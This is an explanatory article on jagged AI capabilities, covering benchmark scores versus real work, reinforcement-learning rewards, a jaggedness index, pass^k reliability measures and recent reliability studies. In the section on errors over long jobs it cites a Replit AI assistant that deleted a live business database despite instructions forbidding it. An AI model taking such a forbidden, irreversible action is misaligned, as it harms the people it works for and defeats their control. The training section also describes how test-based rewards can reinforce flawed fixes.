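# Jagged AI capabilities and the gap between benchmark scores and reliable work

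## What jagged capabilities are, and how models are trained and tested

Jaggedness, in artificial intelligence, is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses markedly different from that of humans. A jagged model may solve a problem that experts cannot and then fail at something most people find easy. The term applies mainly to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to the agents that companies build on them to write software or operate a computer over many steps. Developers advertise these systems by their test scores, but systems with high scores have often been unreliable at work.

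Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave an everyday example in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A user asks a coding model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug. When the user points that out, the model fixes the second bug and brings back the first, and the two can keep alternating. Sutskever found this behavior hard to reconcile with the same models' results on difficult tests. He suspected that developers had designed training around the tests and that the models generalized poorly.

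That example is a year old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a 2026 model, reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems that runs up to research level, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles. By then the model had helped solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. It also fills in forms, updates customer records and troubleshoots software, and OpenAI reported that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Yet Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported on November 17, 2026 that the research group had tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the group's standard for an employee, although those two lead its index of AI capabilities. This is narrow evidence,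 because it reflects one organization's standard for its own work, but it suggests that the gap Sutskever described persists in models newer than the ones he had in mind.

### Where the idea comes from

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar observation in 1988. He wrote that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests and at checkers fairly easily, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is difficult or impossible. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) notes that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which people find hard to do in their heads, but did not match people at marking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Moravec's explanation was that evolution had refined perception and movement over a billion years, while abstract thought is recent and only seems hard.

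In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan (2026) objects that nobody has tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as telling how bright an image is. Others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both. AI researchers find neither kind interesting, so they talk about the tasks on which people and machines differ, which makes the paradox seem to hold everywhere. The objection applies to jaggedness too, because people choose which embarrassing failures to collect. Such a collection can show that a task's difficulty for people is sometimes a misleading guide to its difficulty for machines, but not how often.

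*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) brought the word "jagged" into the discussion. It proposed that AI has a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that of two tasks that look equally difficult to a professional, AI may do one well and the other poorly. To test this, the researchers ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. Each consultant first did a comparable task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course in prompting.

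About half of the consultants, 385 of them, worked through 18 linked tasks on inventing a shoe for a neglected market, from brainstorming to a press release. The other 373 had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most room to grow. The spreadsheet for that case looked complete, but the interview notes beside it held details that changed the answer, and the researchers had designed and pretested the case so that GPT-4 would go wrong without human guidance. The journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in March 2026, gives these averages:

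| Group | Quality on shoe tasks (1–10) | Shoe tasks completed | Correct on brand case | Coherence score on brand case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.38 | 82% | 84.5% | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 5.68 | 91% | 70.6% | 6.90 |
| GPT-4 and prompting course | 5.86 | 93% | 60% | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders marked their answers about 32% higher (the 2023 draft had put the gain in quality above 40%). On the brand case, AI users gave the correct answer about 19 percentage points less often, and the course in prompting did not prevent this. The last column shows that the groups that were wrong more often also wrote more coherent recommendations, which should concern managers.

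Dell'Acqua and colleagues used a model from April 2023, a single brand case, and a case they had built to trip the model up. They also measured people working with AI, so some of the loss came from consultants trusting the output too much. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary professional work can contain such traps without the professionals noticing, but it doesn't estimate how common they are.

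Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to the models themselves rather than to people using AI. In a July 2024 post, he used the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe models that solve complex mathematics problems but get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. According to *Phrase*, O'Toole's (2026) note on the term's origin, Ethan Mollick, who co-authored the consultant study, replied three minutes later with a link to it, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have seen it before.

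Human skills are also uneven, so whether a model counts as jagged depends on what it is compared with. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the aggregate performance of a human population as the baseline. By their definition, a model would be smooth if it had the same strengths and weaknesses as people, or if it were worse than people by the same margin at everything.

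### How developers train a model

Developers start with pretraining, for which they gather nearly all the text they can get, such as web pages, books and video transcripts. The model receives a passage with the next word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of connections in the network, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. *Jagged Intelligence* (Melanie Mitchell, The Yale Review, 2026) gives the example of a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he …, where "deserved" should become likely and "grapes" very unlikely. The program repeats this over a vast body of text. Sutskever told Patel that developers don't have to think hard about which text to include, because they include all of it.

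A pretrained model continues text and needs further training before it will hold a conversation or follow instructions. Developers first train the model on example conversations, then have people choose the better of several answers and train it on those choices. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) describes both stages as short compared with reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, which became a standard stage in 2025. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training adjusts the model toward the attempts that scored well. Karpathy attributes most of that year's progress to longer RL runs on models of about the same size as before.

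People have to choose and build the tasks used in RL. Chris Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who do this work for Epoch AI. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings in which it takes them. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. One environment might be a code repository containing a bug, with a grader that runs the repository's tests. Another might be a copy of Airbnb, where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, or a copy of Excel, where it must build a table of revenue by region. AI companies build some environments themselves and buy others from specialist startups, commonly at $200 to $2,000 a task. Mathematics and coding came first because their answers are easy to check, and office work has since become a major area of growth.

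A small example shows what a reward does. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at repairing a bug, and the tests pass on two of them. The grader gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

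The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The training program then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the successful attempts slightly more probable and every token in the failed attempts slightly less probable. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) applies this method to a small model that controls robots by writing code. In each round, the model attempts 16 task instances eight times each, and training adjusts both its reasoning and its code. If all eight attempts at a task pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Builders therefore look for tasks that the current model solves occasionally.

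A reward of 1 shows only that an attempt passed the tests. An elegant repair and a clumsy one earn the same reward if both pass, and training reinforces every step of a passing attempt, including wrong turns the model later corrected. What counts as a repair also depends on the tests. If an environment based on Sutskever's loop tests only for the second bug, an attempt that removes that bug while restoring the first still earns 1, so training makes such attempts more likely. With an added test for the first bug, the same attempt would earn 0. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, includes tests that fail before the repair and should pass after it, as well as tests that already pass and should keep passing. Whether a training environment includes both kinds depends on who built it and how carefully.

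Coverage is how much of the range of tasks a model will face was included in its training. Pretraining covers roughly what people have written down, while RL covers the tasks that people chose to build.

Generalization is success on tasks that differ from those in training. For example, a model has generalized if it practiced fixing bugs only in Python and then fixes one in a language it has hardly seen. A model could fail on a new task because its training didn't cover similar tasks or because it generalizes poorly, and researchers disagree about which of these explains most jaggedness.

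### How developers test a model, and what the scores leave open

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GSM8K, for instance, has over eight thousand elementary-school word problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Benchmarks become less useful for comparison as models improve. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, close to the estimated level of human experts. OpenAI's o1 reached 91.8% the following year, which left little room to tell later models apart. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), by mid-2026 developers were judging their flagship models mainly on long tasks that require taking action rather than answering lists of questions.

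This change brought benchmarks closer to training. Agent benchmarks and RL environments both have an instruction, a set of tools and a grader. Barber and Denain found that customers use the same products for training and benchmarking, though one startup employee estimated that requests for training were 10 to 20 times as common.

Models with the same score can behave very differently. A model that scores 50% on a hundred tasks may solve the same fifty every time and never solve the rest, so a user can learn which tasks to give it. Another model with that score may solve each task on half of its attempts, so a user has to check its work on all of them. The score also doesn't show whether the hundred tasks resemble any work an employer needs done.

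Discussions of jaggedness often treat three questions as one. The first is whether abilities are uneven across tasks, which Karpathy's decimals and the consultants' two assignments address. The second is whether a model succeeds consistently at a task it is able to do. Mitchell describes models that answer a question correctly in one wording but fail on an equivalent one, and cites Apple researchers who lowered several models' scores on simple arithmetic problems by adding an irrelevant detail, such as that five of the kiwis were rather small. The third is whether a score predicts useful work, which only a comparison with actual work, like Epoch AI's, tests directly.

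Unevenness, inconsistency and misleading test scores are separate problems, and a machine can have one without the others. A pocket calculator is extremely uneven by human standards, but it is perfectly consistent, and its results on a test of sums are an excellent guide to how it will do in an accounts office. Sutskever's coding model had already fixed the first bug once, so it had the ability but failed to apply it consistently. He described this when asked why AI's economic impact lagged so far behind its test scores. Such inconsistency may well be part of the reason, but one anecdote isn't enough to tell how large a part.

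## Drawing up a profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses

Anecdotes about decimals and software bugs can show that a model is uneven, but not how uneven it is or whether its successor has improved. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure unevenness. An evaluator chooses a list of abilities and a group of people, then measures how far the model's score on each ability is from the group's average. These distances make up the model's jaggedness profile, and their spread is its jaggedness index, J. The researchers calculated J only for a two-task example and left fuller measurements to others.

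### Choosing the abilities and the people

A profile can reveal weaknesses only in the abilities it covers. One option is to cover broad cognitive abilities such as reasoning and memory. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading classification of human abilities, has about ten to twenty broad categories, few enough to show users on one page. *A Definition of AGI* uses ten categories, with a well-educated adult as the baseline, and reports that current models are strong in knowledge-heavy areas but have critical deficits elsewhere. Psychologists drew up these categories for people, however, so the categories may leave out skills that only machines have. It's also unclear whether a model that does well on a memory test will do well at a job that needs memory.

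A list of practical skills, such as coding and writing, is easier for a buyer to interpret and fits many existing benchmarks, but it is hard to decide where to stop. The American O\*NET database has 232 work activities and the European ESCO classification about 14,000 skills, so any usable list is a partly arbitrary selection. Morris and colleagues also consider a list based on deployed impact, or what people and companies use models for. That would interest policymakers, but it lags behind the technology and changes as the economic value of tasks changes. For an employer with a particular job in mind, the obvious place to start is the practical skills the job requires.

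According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, a related method called ADeLe describes benchmarks and models on the same broad dimensions of capability, which lets researchers predict how a model will do on tasks it has not yet tried.

The evaluator must also choose which people to compare the model with. Scores for ordinary adults are easier to find, but experts are the better comparison for skilled work, such as programming in cybersecurity. This choice can determine whether the model scores above or below the humans. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* collected human scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. People with or pursuing doctorates in the relevant field scored 81.2% in one study and 69.7% in another, while similarly qualified people from other fields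 scored 21.9%. A model scoring 75% would be far above the people from other fields, and either above or below the experts depending on the study. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that human baselines must become more rigorous before such comparisons mean much.

### Turning scores into an index

Tests use different scales, and people vary more on some than on others. Morris and colleagues therefore convert each score to a z-score, the number of human standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. They then clip it, which means replacing any value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself:

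z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the model's score on task i, μᵢ and σᵢ are the human average and standard deviation on that task, and C is the limit, which the researchers suggest setting to 3. Without a limit, one vastly superhuman ability could dominate the profile, and a task that no person can do could produce an infinite value. If human scores follow a normal distribution, a limit of 3 is close to the 99.9th percentile. The researchers also mention scaling by the median absolute deviation, which is hardly affected by extreme values and needs no limit.

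The index is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

J = √[(1/N) × Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)²]

N is the number of tasks and z̄′ is the average of the clipped scores. Squaring the differences keeps peaks and valleys from canceling out. J ranges from 0 to C. It is 0 when a model has the same z-score on every task, whether that score is above or below people's, so J means little without the average z-score.

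The paper's example uses two of Google's Gemini models. The mathematics scores come from AIME 2025, a 15-question exam for high-school students who have done well in an earlier contest. The visual reasoning scores come from ARC-AGI-1, in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

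| Model | Task | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average of 1.99 and −1.02 is 0.49. Each z-score lies about 1.50 from that average, so J is 1.50. With only two tasks, J is always half the gap between the two z-scores. Gemini 3 Pro has an average of 1.38 and a J of 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks, and its profile is smoother because its visual reasoning improved more than its mathematics.

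### How fragile the index is

Suppose an evaluator adds a third task and Gemini 3 Pro gets a z-score of −2 on it. Its J would rise from 0.91 to about 1.76, above the 1.50 its predecessor got on two tasks, even though the model hasn't changed. J values are therefore comparable only between models that took the same tests, and an evaluator who picks the tests after seeing the results can make a model look smoother or more jagged.

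Clipping creates a different problem, because it hides any improvement beyond the limit. If a model is four standard deviations above people at some task and its successor is ten above, both count as 3. Morris and colleagues hope that changes in J will give early warning of dangerous new abilities, but a clipped J would not reflect this kind of improvement.

In this example, a model would reach the maximum score on the tests before the limit applies. A perfect score of 15 on AIME is only 2.50 standard deviations above the average, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 is only 1.57 above. A model that answered every question correctly on both would have a J of 0.47, which reflects only the tests' maximum scores.

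The human baselines also come from different groups, with a selected group of strong students for mathematics and crowd workers recruited online for visual reasoning. Ordinary adults would score far lower on AIME. If using them as the baseline raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score to the limit of 3, its J would be 2.01 instead of 1.50.

The visual reasoning figures have a subtler flaw. They come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which gave 946 people up to five puzzles each from a set of 400. The 22.8% is the standard deviation, across puzzles, of the share of people who solved each one. It measures how much the puzzles differ in difficulty, but calculating the z-score requires the standard deviation of people's scores. The figures therefore don't support the Google DeepMind paper's conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed at about the level of the bottom 16% of people.

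LeGris and colleagues also reported that 33.8% of participants solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. Those two groups alone imply a standard deviation between people of at least 33 percentage points, although some of that spread is luck because each person saw so few puzzles. Using 33 in the formula changes Gemini 2.5 Pro's visual reasoning score from −1.02 to about −0.7 and lowers its J to about 1.3. The score also depends on how many attempts are counted, because people averaged 64.2% with three tries at each puzzle but 47.8% on their first try.

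Finally, the method compares a model on its own with people who have no tools, but customers use a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol's results improved when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed its history as it grew long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this newer model scored 62.7% with the organization's standard harness, compared with 99.9% in OpenAI's launch announcement. Whether visual puzzles look like a solved problem therefore depends on which score the profile uses.

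An employer can avoid several of these problems by keeping the whole profile and ignoring J. To be useful, the profile would need to cover the tasks in the job, compare the model with people who do that job, and come from tests in the harness the employer will use. Even then, average scores would not show whether the model succeeds every time.

### People are uneven too

Everyone is better at some tasks than others, and Morris and colleagues argue that this is true even of a population's average. They therefore count only a model's departures from that human pattern as jaggedness, which the formula measures by subtracting the human average separately for each task.

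This defines the word, but the index still needs a point of comparison, because an individual person scored with the same formula would not get 0. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, note that people's scores on different ability tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. People with good memories tend to have good spatial skills too, but there are many exceptions.

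A reader can't tell whether a J of 0.9 is remarkable without comparing it with people's J. If people took two tests with normally distributed scores that correlate at 0.5, their average J would be about 0.4. About 7% of them would have a J above Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, and about 0.3% would exceed Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. By the paper's figures, then, the older model is more uneven than almost anyone, while the newer one is within the ordinary human range. People's J also depends on the number of tests, and with a long list a typical person's J would be around 0.7.

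### Whether one general factor explains the differences between models

Benchmarks mostly agree on how models rank, even though each model's abilities are uneven. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and only somewhat lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories.

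Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this agreement to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a single number for capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise from there. On benchmarks with more than 25 recorded scores, this one number per model accounted for 71% of the variation on average. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses the same method.

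On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its general capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures the most of what remains. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its main weights were all positive, so a model with a high value tended to do well on most benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant. Models ranked high on it if they were good at operating computers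 and other long tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-ranked were all versions of Claude. The pattern has since weakened. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the mathematics performance of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 was within one point of their general level, a smaller gap than for earlier versions.

Other researchers found an even larger common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks to one factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70% and reports up to two more factors that passed a statistical test. In people, one factor usually explains 40% to 60% of the variance across ability tests.

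Models' abilities may not really be more unified than people's, though. A 2025 model beats a 2023 model at nearly everything, and that alone makes benchmark scores correlate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured this effect with 19 models and five benchmarks. Removing the trend over time reduced the share of variance explained by one factor from 90% to 77%. So the common factor is partly an effect of release dates, but most of it remains.

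Krakauer also suggests that the factor is weakening as models specialize, because it explained only 64% of the variance among the newest models in his data. But that group had only four models, which is too few to show a trend. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the largest would explain a big share of the variance even if the scores were random.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor, which bear on whether jaggedness reflects poor generalization or uneven coverage. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The Claude pattern slightly favors the contingent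 explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics, but Epoch AI does not treat it as strong evidence. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. If scores on it still followed general capability, that would favor the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what developers have trained for, so it is hard for them to identify such a benchmark.

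### Why a common factor and jaggedness can coexist

A common factor can explain how models differ from one another even when each model is jagged relative to people. Suppose three invented models score 60%, 75% and 90% on a science test, and 20%, 35% and 50% on visual puzzles. The models rank in the same order on both tests, and a single number per model explains every difference between the models. If people average 40% on the science test and 80% on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 25 points on each, the models' z-scores are 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0 in science and −2.4, −1.8 and −1.2 on the puzzles, so each model has a J of 1.6.

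The factor analysis misses this because it first subtracts the average model's score on each benchmark, which also removes any weakness that all the models share. Epoch AI's index has the same limit. Epoch AI notes that the index reflects how difficult tasks are for AIs, which may differ from how difficult they are for people. A buyer can use such an index to choose between models, but not to find out whether even the best of them can do something that any new employee could.

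When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to this scale as if they were models, the average human scored higher than domain experts. Researchers had mostly tested ordinary people on common-sense questions, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI, so correct answers raised their score a great deal. They had tested experts mainly on hard science. The lab got the expected order only after it dropped eight of the 38 benchmarks, and experts then scored level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lab thinks missing data explains much of the anomaly, since it had no scores for average people on the hardest tests.

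The lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaced the single scale with four and predicted held-out scores much better. By late August 2026, the leading models were above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average human but were still behind experts. The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and it had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill. Four of its ten runs settled on a different solution, in which the best models were still below the average human on the puzzles.

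## Measuring whether a model succeeds every time

Most benchmark scores are averages, but an employer who plans to give a model the same kind of job every day needs to know how likely it is to succeed every time. Researchers estimate this by running each task several times and calculating the share of tasks on which every run succeeds.

### Counting one success, any success or every success

Suppose a model has a probability p of succeeding at a task, and no attempt affects the others. Then:

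pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@1 is the chance of success in a single attempt, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If pass@1 is 97% for a task, pass@4 is above 99.99%, while pass^4 is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. For a whole benchmark, evaluators calculate the measure for each task and average the results.

Evaluators don't know p in advance, so they estimate it from a limited number of runs. A standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. For example, six runs can form 15 groups of four. If one of the six runs failed, only five groups exclude the failed run, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%, even though the model succeeded on 83% of its runs.

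The right measure depends on whether anything checks the work before it is used. A mathematician with a proof checker can run a model a hundred times and keep one proof that passes, so pass@k is the right measure. Pass^k is better for a customer-service agent, because its replies usually go straight to the customer.

Two models can answer a similar share of questions correctly at least once but differ widely in how many they answer correctly every time. For *VIALS-AA* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis asked models 161 questions about scientific images, three times each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro each answered about three quarters of the questions correctly at least once. But Astra answered 63% correctly all three times, while Kimi answered 45%. Kimi therefore gave both right and wrong answers to about 30% of the questions, compared with about 12%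 for Astra.

### Errors that repeat and errors that come and go

Pass@k and pass^k can distinguish models with the same average score. For example, Model A might fail 3% of its attempts at every task, while Model B fails every attempt at 3% of the tasks and never fails the others.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 97% | 97% |
| pass@4 | over 99.99% | 97% |
| pass^4 | 88.5% | 97% |
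| pass^16 | 61.4% | 97% |

Model B is easier to manage, but only if users can recognize the kind of task it fails on, such as processing handwritten invoices, and give those tasks to a person.

Repeating a question can catch Model A's errors, but not Model B's. If Model A answers each question three times and the user takes the majority answer, accuracy rises to about 99.7%, at three times the cost. Voting needs answers that are short enough to compare, so it suits reading a number off an invoice much better than redesigning a database.

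### How errors add up over a long job

Agents often work through dozens of steps, and a failure at any of them may ruin the result. If a job has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of a flawless job is 0.99^100, or 37%. The same calculation for other success rates gives:

| Success rate per step | 4 steps | 16 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.6% | 18.5% | 0.003% |
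| 97% | 88.5% | 61.4% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 85.1% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 90.5% |

This arithmetic is too pessimistic for most real agents because it assumes that they never fix a mistake. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. If an agent fixes a fraction r of its errors, the chance of a lasting failure at each step falls from 1% to 1% × (1 − r). An agent that fixes half of its errors completes 61% of hundred-step jobs, and one that fixes 90% of them completes about 90%, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and fixed none.

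Recovering from errors seems to matter a great deal in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, attributes models' progress on longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

An agent can only repair an error that it can see and undo. In Sutskever's example, a coding model fixed each of two bugs by bringing back the other, so it made no progress. Some errors are permanent. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live business database despite instructions forbidding it.

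The calculation also assumes that failures are spread evenly across jobs. If they cluster, more jobs succeed. In the extreme case, all the failed steps fall in the same 1% of jobs and the other 99% finish without an error. The average success rate per step therefore isn't enough to predict how many jobs will succeed, so evaluators have to measure repeated success directly.

### Humanity's First Exam

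In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark of easy questions that measures whether a model succeeds every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts, 316 with images and 228 with text only. The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants that have different wording, objects or layout but the same logic. In one prompt, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models had no web search and could not run code, so the results reflect the models and not a harness.

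The main score on Humanity's First Exam is family pass^4. It requires a model to answer correctly on four attempts at each of the four prompts in a family, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers estimated the score by running each prompt six times.

The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly in a single attempt, and all had a family pass@4 of 100%. Their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4, at 92.4%. Faisal reports 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

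If errors were independent and evenly spread, a model with a 97% success rate would have an 88.5% chance of four successes in a row, but only a 61% chance of sixteen. The leading models' 85.8% is far above the 61% expected for sixteen, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families.

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors appear to be concentrated in a small share of families. It answered 97.8% of prompts correctly in a single attempt, so evenly spread errors would have given it a family pass^4 of about 70%. Its actual score of 92.4% would fit a model that never errs on about 92% of families and gets roughly 29% of answers wrong in the rest. That is closer to Model B than to Model A, which helps anyone who can identify the error-prone families in advance.

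A model that occasionally fails each of the four prompts in a family is inconsistent between runs, while one that fails just one of them nearly every time is sensitive to small changes in the question. Family pass^4 penalizes both, so a user deciding whether to rerun the model or reword the question also needs the scores for individual prompts.

Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. Some of the gap may come from abilities the models lack rather than from inconsistency, because lucky guesses raise family pass@4, which Kelly and colleagues treat as the ceiling of what a model can do. For example, the right answer to the question about mugs is four. A model that couldn't count them and guessed evenly among three, four and five would be right at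 least once in four attempts 80% of the time.

#### What the failure rates can't tell a user

The researchers selected questions that models had failed, so the exam does not estimate how often models fail ordinary easy questions. They started from mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new seed prompts of the same kinds. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five models were available in May and June 2026 and included GPT-5.5 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

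This filter strongly favors difficult questions. If every panel model failed a question 1% of the time, the question would have only an 18% chance of producing at least one error in the 20 attempts and getting through. If every model failed it 10% of the time, that chance would be 88%. Seeds also had to have "Shock Value", meaning that failing them would look absurd for such a capable model. Narayanan's objection to Moravec's paradox applies here, since people picked the questions for the contrast between human and machine. The filter does help compare models, because questions that every model always gets right can't distinguish between them.

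Human raters also make mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% in a single attempt, and at least three of four raters answered each seed in the final set correctly. The best models were more accurate than the average rater, although the models' figure also covers the variants. If a person's errors were independent, someone with a 90.8% success rate would give 16 correct answers in a row only 21% of the time. Human errors probably cluster too, so a fair comparison would require people to answer whole families repeatedly.

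#### Why more reasoning helped less with images

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. These included misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Images accompany 58% of the prompts, so models erred about twice as often on prompts with images as on those without.

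Kelly and colleagues found that having models reason more before answering helped far less with visual errors than with text and symbols. One likely reason is that reasoning can't correct a misread image if every later step relies on the same misreading. In an Artificial Analysis example that fits this explanation, the task was to estimate a protein's weight from a spot on a laboratory gel. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times over 27 turns and gave the wrong range, apparently because it relied on the printed label instead of the faint spot beside it. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly in six turns.

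For a buyer, a higher reasoning setting is therefore worth trying on text but may do little for jobs that depend on reading images. The exam wasn't designed to show whether the visual errors come from gaps in training.

### The Princeton study of agents

Kelly and colleagues tested single questions. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, studied agents that use tools over several steps. They took their definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The definition has four dimensions, so it covers more than whether an agent succeeds consistently.

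| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same | Run each task several times |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with failed tools, rearranged data and reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
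| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Compare confidence with success on each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, such as a ban on exposing personal data, and how much harm results | Have a language model look for violations, and weight them by severity |

These dimensions contain twelve measurements, each scored from 0 to 1. The overall score averages the first three dimensions. The researchers left out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

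For consistency of outcome, they use this formula:

C = (1/T) × Σ(2pₜ − 1)²

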